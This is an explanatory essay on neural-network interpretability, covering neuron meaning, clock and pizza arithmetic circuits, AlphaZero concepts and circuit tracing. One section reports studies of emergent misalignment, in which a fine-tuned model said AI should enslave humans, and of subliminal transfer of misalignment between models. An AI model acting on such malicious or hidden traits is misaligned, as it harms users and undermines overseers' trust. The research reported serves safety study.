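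A neuron with one function at each pole may have two functions in total, so 90% of poles is not the same as 90% of neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and twice as many poles, so 2% to 4% of the poles would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 that nobody understands.

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model have one main meaning. With a sample that size, chance would usually shift the figure by no more than four percentage points. But the two figures aren't like-for-like, because the 2023 project scored a written explanation by how well a language model could use it to simulate the neuron's activations, which is a much stricter test than asking whether a neuron has one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in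 his newsletter, thezvi, that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison either, and in that case the models differ as well.

Nanda objects that the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata accepts that the figures depend on where one draws the line, especially on whether weak activations count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He says the proportion of neurons with one job is only a rough guide, and that the reason several things share a neuron matters more. If they share it because they are similar, someone can work out the connection, but an arbitrary mixture would have no connection to find.

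His judgement alone would not be enough to support that answer, because a determined person can find something in common between almost any two things. A better test is whether a description predicts what a neuron will do on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Goodfire published on 10 November.

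They first checked whether it is fair to ignore weak activations. Each time the model ran, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. So the strong activations account for most of the model's performance on ordinary text, though this average could hide rare cases where the weak ones matter.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the researchers thought such a repair could fix. A model could also use the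 descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A description vague enough to fit anything would fail the last two tests, so those tests partly answer Nanda's objection. Tigges and colleagues also claim less than the original essay. They found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

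Some of the best independent evidence comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who studied only the neuron's inputs would call it polysemantic, because the two topics are unrelated, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John".

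A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, since a neuron could add different concepts in different cases. But it suggests that the arbitrary mixtures that led researchers away from neurons are uncommon in what a neuron contributes, where they would do the most harm.

### From readable neurons to a readable network

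Knowing what the parts represent is only one of the four kinds of knowledge about a mind. In the tiny network, someone who knows what h1 and h2 represent might still not know the output, because it depends on the weights that combine them.

Nanda's more important objection is that researchers also have to explain how neurons work together. For this reason, he called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list of what each neuron means wouldn't reveal this. Even when each neuron has only one meaning, 1.6 million of them form more than a trillion pairs, and most computations involve far more than two neurons.

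Cammarata answers that understanding part of a network makes the rest easier to understand. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each piece filled in limits what its neighbours can be. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one dangerous concept, because something like deception is probably made of many smaller parts that people don't yet have names for. He also says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If so, size would help researchers as well as hinder them. But he calls it "highly speculative" that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs. Researchers also have no answer key to check their work against, as crossword solvers do.

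Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, although their number had seemed to show that facts were too spread out to read. This offers some support for the idea that people can understand readable neurons in combination, at least when a model is recalling a fact. Recalling a fact is much simpler than making a plan, but researchers have begun to trace longer computations with other tools, such as attribution graphs.

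Yudkowsky was not persuaded that the outlook had changed much. IBTimes UK reports that he answered the essay with a parable, and Mowshowitz read him as only slightly less worried about catastrophe. By the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares took from Deep Blue, a short description of a neuron's strongest activations still falls far short. But if someone can use a description to write new text that activates a neuron more strongly than ever, that description is already better than the loose associations they say interpretability usually finds.

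Readable neurons have had mixed results in practical work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons chosen for what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than simple classifiers, but they require training a second network, which takes a lot of compute, while neurons are already part of the model.

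## What the training setup leaves undetermined

Researchers can predict from word counts, before looking inside a model, that it will arrange the months in a circle. Small networks trained to do arithmetic also learn circles. Researchers understand some of these networks almost completely, so they can check how much of the finished network was determined by the training setup and how much was left to chance.

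### Adding numbers on a clock

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 7 + 8 is 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a "clock" with 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but got most of the others wrong. It took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the others right.

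By then, the network was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

The numbers can also go round the circle in a different order. With steps of 150 degrees, 7 is at 330 degrees (after removing full turns) and 8 is at 120. These angles again add up to 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90, and 3 is again at 90 degrees. Steps of 60 degrees would fail, because 3 and 9 would both be at 180.

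The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs and w is the step. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

Using several step sizes at once makes the right answer stand out. On the 12-hour clock with steps of 30 degrees, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87. With steps of 150 degrees, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. If we add the two sets of scores, 3 gets 2 and no other hour gets more than 1.

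Nanda and colleagues trained five networks with the same setup but different random seeds, which determine the starting weights. All five added angles, but they used different steps. In this table, a frequency of 14 means a step of 14/113 of a full turn.

| Network | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
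| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The 56 distinct frequencies allow about 3.8 million possible sets of five. The researchers confirmed that the networks relied on the frequencies in the table. Removing any one of the main run's five frequencies from its output raised the loss sharply, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

The task explains the circle, because moving one input along by one place always moves the answer along by one place. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses symmetries like this to predict the geometry for several kinds of modular arithmetic. But the theory doesn't determine the step around the circle. Its formula for addition sets the step with a whole number, q, and any q that has no factor in common with the size of the clock will work.

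Knowing the symmetry also helps researchers read networks that seem unreadable. Networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been arranging the numbers around the circle in the wrong order. On a clock with seven numbers, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. Since 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, their product is the ninth, which is the same as the third, or 6. Arranging the numbers by power therefore turns multiplication into addition, and the network's frequencies are then few and clear.

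### Which matrices a network learns

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to predict the result of one shuffle followed by another.

Mathematicians can assign each shuffle a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. They call this a representation, a different sense of the word from the one used so far. The simplest useful one gives each shuffle a single number, 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd shuffles combine to make an even one, just as −1 times −1 is 1. Each sign is shared by 60 shuffles, so the sign alone can't identify the answer, and a network also needs larger matrices.

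Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply matrices like these. But across 50 random seeds, the networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. Most often a network learned two, typically the signs and a set of four-by-four matrices. The researchers had expected networks to tend to learn smaller matrices, but some learned five-by-five ones. The networks also learned one four-by-four set more often than another that would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

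The group determines which representations are possible, but not which ones a particular network will use. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the choice as something researchers still discover after the fact. In some cases a theorem settles it, and Levine cites a result by Marchetti and colleagues about networks whose output stays the same when a group operation shifts the input. Under certain conditions on the weights, such a network must contain all of the group's basic representations, and researchers could read the group's whole multiplication table from its weights.

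### Two methods with the same answers

The random seed changes the details of the method a network learns, but small changes to the training setup can change the method itself. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add on a clock with 59 numbers. Some added angles as Nanda's networks did, and others used a different method. Zhong and colleagues call these the clock and pizza algorithms, respectively.

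A pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3. They are at 210 and 240 degrees, so their midpoint is at 225 degrees. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is at 45 degrees, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, as if the circle were cut into slices.

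The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the answers are 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different steps, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When the researchers kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 33%, compared with 91% with three circles.

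Both kinds of network are perfectly accurate when intact, so nobody could distinguish them by their answers alone. Their internal scores differ, because a pizza network scores the right answer lower when the inputs are far apart on the circle. With a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in one network's scores, while the clock formula explained only about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues can partly explain which method a network learns. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. When the researchers gradually reduced how much attention could vary with the input, the networks switched from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm. Wider networks, whose ordinary layers are more powerful, switched sooner.

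Training doesn't even guarantee a circle. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not fully analyse.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the differences are shallower than they look. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 7 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and the only hour on a 12-hour clock that fits both is 3. Similarly, in both clocks and pizzas, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers close together on its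 own circle, and the network picks the number that fits all the groups.

The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies will grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size in networks that have more than one hidden layer or that learn their own embeddings. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes the related proposal that these networks all approximate the same geometric map but break it into different steps.

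Whether clocks and pizzas count as one method or two depends on how much detail a description includes. The shared description explains why such different networks succeed and predicts how many frequencies they need. But working out what a middle layer represents, or which inputs will cause errors if part of the network is damaged, still requires knowing which method the network uses. The shared algorithm also starts by picking frequencies at random, so it doesn't predict which ones a network will have.

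### Where the choice of method matters

In modular addition, the choice of frequency is harmless because every choice gives the same answers. The choice between two methods matters when they agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. The two small exclusive-or networks described earlier give the same four answers when each input is 0 or 1. If the inputs are 3 and 0, one returns −1 and the other returns 3, and the original four examples give no reason to prefer either answer.

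Large networks have far more freedom than this. Levine cites a proof by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples, even random ones, where d is the number of values in each input. Low training error alone therefore rules out very little, and which solution the network reaches depends largely on the learning rule.

Nanda's networks show how much can depend on a detail of that rule, even when the training data and correct answers stay the same. Part of the rule, weight decay, steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need smaller ones. Without it or some similar pressure, the networks memorised the training pairs and never learned to add. On a smaller clock with 53 numbers, they failed to learn addition at the original strength of weight decay but succeeded when the researchers made it five times stronger.

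Agents that learn from rewards can go wrong in a similar way. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward couldn't determine which goal the agent learned.

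### Surprises in large models

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more worrying example in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on coding requests paired with replies that contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or offered dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original model did not behave this way.

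The researchers used two comparisons to find the cause. Models stayed well behaved when they were fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code in training examples where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. The change therefore depended on the replies secretly harming someone who had asked for help, since flawed code alone did not cause it.

Researchers at OpenAI later used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside such models, and found a feature that was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give malicious answers, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. This suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened something the model learned in pretraining, which would explain why a narrow set of examples had such broad effects. The interventions are good evidence that the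 feature matters, but they don't show it is the only cause.

In the same year, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers alone, it named owls as its favourite animal far more often. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers probably didn't encode the trait in a way that any reader could decode.

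An invented model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on number tasks is u + v, its preference for owls is u, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u to 1, so its number output also becomes 1. A student whose weights also start at 0 is then trained to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5, which also raises the student's preference for owls to 0.5. If the student's preference for owls were u − v instead, the same training would still raise both weights to 0.5, but the preference would stay at 0.

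In a real network, each weight's effect depends on the values of the others, so networks with different starting weights can differ in the way these two students do. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a teacher that has changed only slightly from the starting point it shares with the student. They showed that one small step of imitation, on any inputs, cannot move the student's weights against the direction in which the teacher's moved. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the proof supports the explanation but doesn't fully establish it for large models. In practice, an engineer could read every line of the training data and find nothing about owls.

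### Whether a better theory would have predicted these results

Across these cases, the training setup constrains what a network computes more than how it computes it. Training corrects a network for wrong answers on its training data, but not for the method it uses to reach right ones. The experiments on belief states fit this pattern. The setup constrains behaviour least on inputs unlike the training data, because the loss never measures that behaviour.

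A defender of the training-setup approach could reply that this limit of current theory isn't permanent. Simon and colleagues expect a learning mechanics that deliberately leaves out some detail. By that standard, it doesn't matter much that nobody can predict whether a network will use frequency 14 or 17. The theory already explains the circle and the approximate number of frequencies, and it gives a plausible reason why more attention favours clocks.

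Emergent misalignment is harder to dismiss as a detail, because it is a large change in behaviour that engineers would want to foresee. With hindsight, someone might have predicted it from the data. A model pretrained on text by many kinds of people has learned that those who secretly sabotage code tend to be malicious in other ways too, and training may more easily make the model resemble such a person in general than only when it writes code. This explanation also fits the comparison with the security class. But it came after the experiment, and it doesn't predict how often a model will misbehave or which other datasets will have the same effect. We could be more confident in a theory that predicted such results before anyone trained the model, as McCracken and colleagues did for the number of frequencies.

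Even a better theory would have to deal with chance. Simon and colleagues count the rule for drawing the starting weights as part of the setup, but the setup doesn't determine which weights a particular run will draw. For group networks, Levine poses the open problem of calculating the probability that training selects each set of representations, given the network's width and the strength of weight decay. A solution would give these probabilities but wouldn't identify the set that a particular network learned. Someone who saved the starting weights could find out by repeating the training, but that would be an experiment, not a prediction. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the starting weights may already contain slight traces of the features the network will learn. If so, researchers could read those traces before training begins.

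## Whether AI systems use concepts that people can learn

Even if researchers could read every part of a network, they might be unable to understand what some parts represent. The extreme case would be what McGinn calls cognitive closure, in which a mind cannot form certain concepts. Researchers can test whether people can learn a particular concept by trying to teach it to them and checking whether they can then apply it.

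### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world.

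AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and some worse ones from the same search, and recorded the network's activations at each position. They looked for a direction, involving as few neurons as possible, along which the preferred continuation scored higher at every step. Suppose there are only two neurons, and the preferred continuation gives activations of (2, 5) and then (3, 6), while a worse one gives (4, 1) and then (3, 2). The direction (0, 1), which counts only the second neuron, separates them because 5 is more than 1 and 6 is more than 2. Such a direction may represent a concept behind AlphaZero's choice. The method would miss any concept that the network doesn't store as a direction.

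To find advanced concepts, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. They then checked whether a student network could learn each candidate concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that, before training, chose the teacher's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

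They also tested whether each concept was new to people. They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. A concept passed if directions from AlphaZero's games could always rebuild it more accurately than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both tests. The novelty test is indirect, because a concept that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could also pass.

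Each grandmaster first tried puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, then studied the sequences of moves AlphaZero chose in those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
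| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up a queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. Without that advance, White would have been lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

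All four players improved, but the sample is very small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, but they call the study only a proof of concept. They also point out that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play on unrelated concepts could have tested this explanation, but the study didn't have one.

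The results also don't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers kept only those that another network learned easily. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The scores support this for some of that knowledge, at least among the best players. However, the researchers could not say exactly what the examples of one concept had in common, so people may be able to use a machine's concept before anyone can put it into words.

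### Whether different networks arrive at the same representations

If any capable system tends to represent the world in the same way, machine concepts are less likely to be foreign to people. Olah and his colleagues guessed in 2020 that similar features appear in different networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues went further and claimed that networks trained on different kinds of data and with different objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

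"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that models' representations should converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger networks are better at finding the best one. It also gives a proof for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption, so that two images appear together exactly as often as their captions do. Some training methods make the similarity of two items approach the same measure of co-occurrence that puts the months in a circle. In the idealised world, a model of the images and a model of the captions would therefore learn the same similarities. Real data don't fit this assumption, because a caption leaves out most of a picture and no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

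To measure alignment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. If three of those captions belonged to three of those images, the score was 0.3. Better language models had higher average scores, but the highest was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

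Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities among the items at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wide networks get higher CKA scores by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs that could match by chance. To correct for these chance effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recorded the best score from each shuffle. If 95% of the shuffled scores were below 0.3, a real score of 0.4 would be corrected to (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.14.

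After this correction, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart the items are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement between vision and language models about neighbours. A collection of only 1,024 images may contain few cars, so both models pick the same ones as neighbours of a photograph of a car. With millions of images, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers expanded the collection to 15 million, the image-text score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision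 models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the fine detail wasn't just noise. The image-text score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which suggests that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues replied to both re-tests in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They attributed at least part of the fall in Koepke's scores to the finer scale of the comparison, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. They also found that correcting for the choice of the best layers could itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They concluded that global convergence is still an open question.

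Alignment also depends on the training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied pairs of simple linear networks that learned the same task from separate, noisy examples. Let S be the ratio of signal to noise, and α the number of training examples divided by the number of input values. When α is above 1, the correlation between the two networks' representations is

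ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1))

With S = 4, this formula gives an alignment of 0.29 when α is 1.1 and 0.8 when α is 2. A similar formula for smaller samples gives 0.33 when α is 0.5, so adding data can lower alignment before raising it. More complex networks trained on real data followed the same pattern. The best-aligned networks didn't always make the best predictions on new data, so alignment alone is weak evidence that networks are approaching a correct model of reality.

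Agreement between networks also doesn't show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to an old puzzle in philosophy, the disjunction problem. If a state of mind occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it could represent horses, or it could represent horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. Two networks could respond in the same way to both animals, but their agreement wouldn't settle which of these they represent, much as the images that activated the cat-and-car neuron didn't settle what it detected.

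### How people and models compare objects

To compare machine concepts with human ones more directly, psychologists show people pictures of three objects and ask which is the odd one out. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million of these judgements, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. A model with only 66 dimensions can predict the choices well. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives "red", "round" and "animal-related" as examples of these dimensions.

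Researchers can give neural networks the same test. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a common method, which scores how similar two images are by multiplying the network's matching activations for them and adding the results. If a cat and a dog score 8, a cat and a car 5, and a dog and a car 3, the car is the odd one out because the cat and dog are the most similar pair. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues instead had large language models make 4.7 million choices about the same 1,854 objects. They again summarised the choices in 66 dimensions that people could interpret.

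But the match with people is incomplete. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the representations of Meta's LLaMA3-70B to predict human choices. The predictions were less accurate than 67.67%, the limit set by how often people agree with one another, and the model differed from people on visual dimensions. The model was at a disadvantage because it had only words, while the people had seen pictures.

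Earlier models were also less consistent across tasks than people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured the same concepts in several ways, such as listing an object's features, rating pairs and picking the odd one out. The structure from GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in the structure from people's choices. However, people's answers agreed well across tasks, while similarities from one of the model's tasks accounted for less than half of the variation in the others. This may not hold for current models.

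Some of what people learn through their senses can also be learned from text. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 judged similarities among colours and among consonants much as people do, though it had no direct experience of either. Models seem to have more trouble with bodily associations, such as how strongly a word brings to mind touch or a hand movement. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that language models may struggle to rate words in this way, but also a study in which fine-tuning a model on some human ratings improved its other ratings. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) notes that people acquire concepts from language as well as from seeing, tasting and grasping things. A model trained only on text therefore lacks one of these sources.

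These studies are good evidence that models learn many human concepts. They provide much less evidence about whether models also learn concepts unfamiliar to people, because all the test objects are things people already know. A model could sort every chair, dog and lorry as people do and still use other concepts that the tests don't cover.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence for foreign features comes from image classifiers. By 2013 researchers knew that a change to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a network classify a dog as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such changes exploit real features of the pictures, rather than meaningless flaws as many people assumed. They changed every picture in a training set this way and relabelled each one with the network's wrong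 answer, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat".

To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. But a new network trained on it correctly classified about 63% of unaltered photographs, where guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. It could have learned this only from the tiny changes, so they must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs. The networks had found patterns that people don't use, even though people had supplied the original photographs and labels.

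Later work made these patterns look less alien. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of images with very small changes of this kind and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the image altered towards "cat" more often than chance, so they were somewhat sensitive to patterns they couldn't consciously see. In the same year, Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were far less useful to networks trained with other objectives, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. The patterns may therefore reflect one way of training more than the structure of the world.

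People can sometimes understand patterns they can't see. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, for example, but instruments can measure it and physicists understand it. If a classifier relies on a faint texture, a researcher could enlarge the texture, describe it mathematically and predict how it will affect the network. Such a texture would be very different from a pattern that no description could make understandable.

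### What human data can guarantee

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote using human concepts. When the next words in a sentence depend on whether a character is jealous, a model that tracks jealousy will predict them better than one that doesn't. This applies the reasoning behind the belief-state experiments to human concepts. It is a good reason to expect a model trained on human text to learn those concepts, and the similarity studies support this.

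But it doesn't rule out other concepts. Text also contains patterns that no writer intended. For example, when a model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, the lists can carry a trace of that liking. The image classifiers show that people can label the right answers without controlling which patterns a network uses to reach them.

Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, training will favour any concept that helps, even one that no person has ever had. The effect should be strongest where systems outperform people, because human text contains no examples of the best methods there. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised him and the commentators.

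AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned entirely through reinforcement learning. It still arrived at many human concepts, presumably because they help anyone who plays by the rules of chess. Its unfamiliar ideas mostly recombined familiar ones, such as giving up a valuable piece or weakening a king's defences. Language models start with human concepts before reinforcement learning begins, so they have even more to build on. But chess has a small board and fixed rules that people already understand. In other fields, such as mathematics, a system's new ideas might contain nothing familiar to help an expert follow them.

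To test whether a model's concepts become harder for people to learn as it improves, researchers could save copies of the model throughout reinforcement learning and look for concepts that appear only in later copies. They would then teach people a random sample of these concepts, including any that were hard for other networks to learn, and give a comparison group lessons on unrelated concepts. If the share that people could learn fell steadily as the model improved, this would support Yampolskiy's view that explanations leave out more as the gap in intelligence between AI and people widens. His view would be harder to defend if the share held steady even when the model was well past human performance.

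Even if a grandmaster failed to learn a concept, that wouldn't prove that people can't learn it. The grandmasters had limited time and saw only a few examples of each concept. They also couldn't play out their own ideas against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them. Schut and colleagues suggest that this would be a better way to teach.

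## How much of a deployed model's reasoning has been read, and how the readings are checked

Besides learning which concepts a model uses, researchers have begun to trace how commercial models combine them to reach individual answers. What we can learn about AI minds from these traces depends on how much of the reasoning they cover and whether they are correct.

### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic published a method for reading a model's reasoning in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led from one prompt to the next word of the answer.

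The researchers start by training a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons, which are the parts that contain its neurons. The transcoder predicts the perceptrons' output from the activations that enter them, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes the activations at one place. It must make its predictions with only a few features active at a time, drawn from a large set (30 million for Haiku). People label these features as they do an autoencoder's.

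In tests on a small 18-layer model, the largest version of the substitute chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. So for each prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the model's. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model, but only on that prompt.

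With the attention patterns and corrections fixed, each feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight to a later feature, whose input is the sum of all the contributions. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature for saying "Austin", while a feature for capitals has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4. The Texas feature contributes 1 and the capitals feature contributes 1.2. The corrections also contribute, and although nobody can interpret them, they show roughly how much the explanation leaves out.

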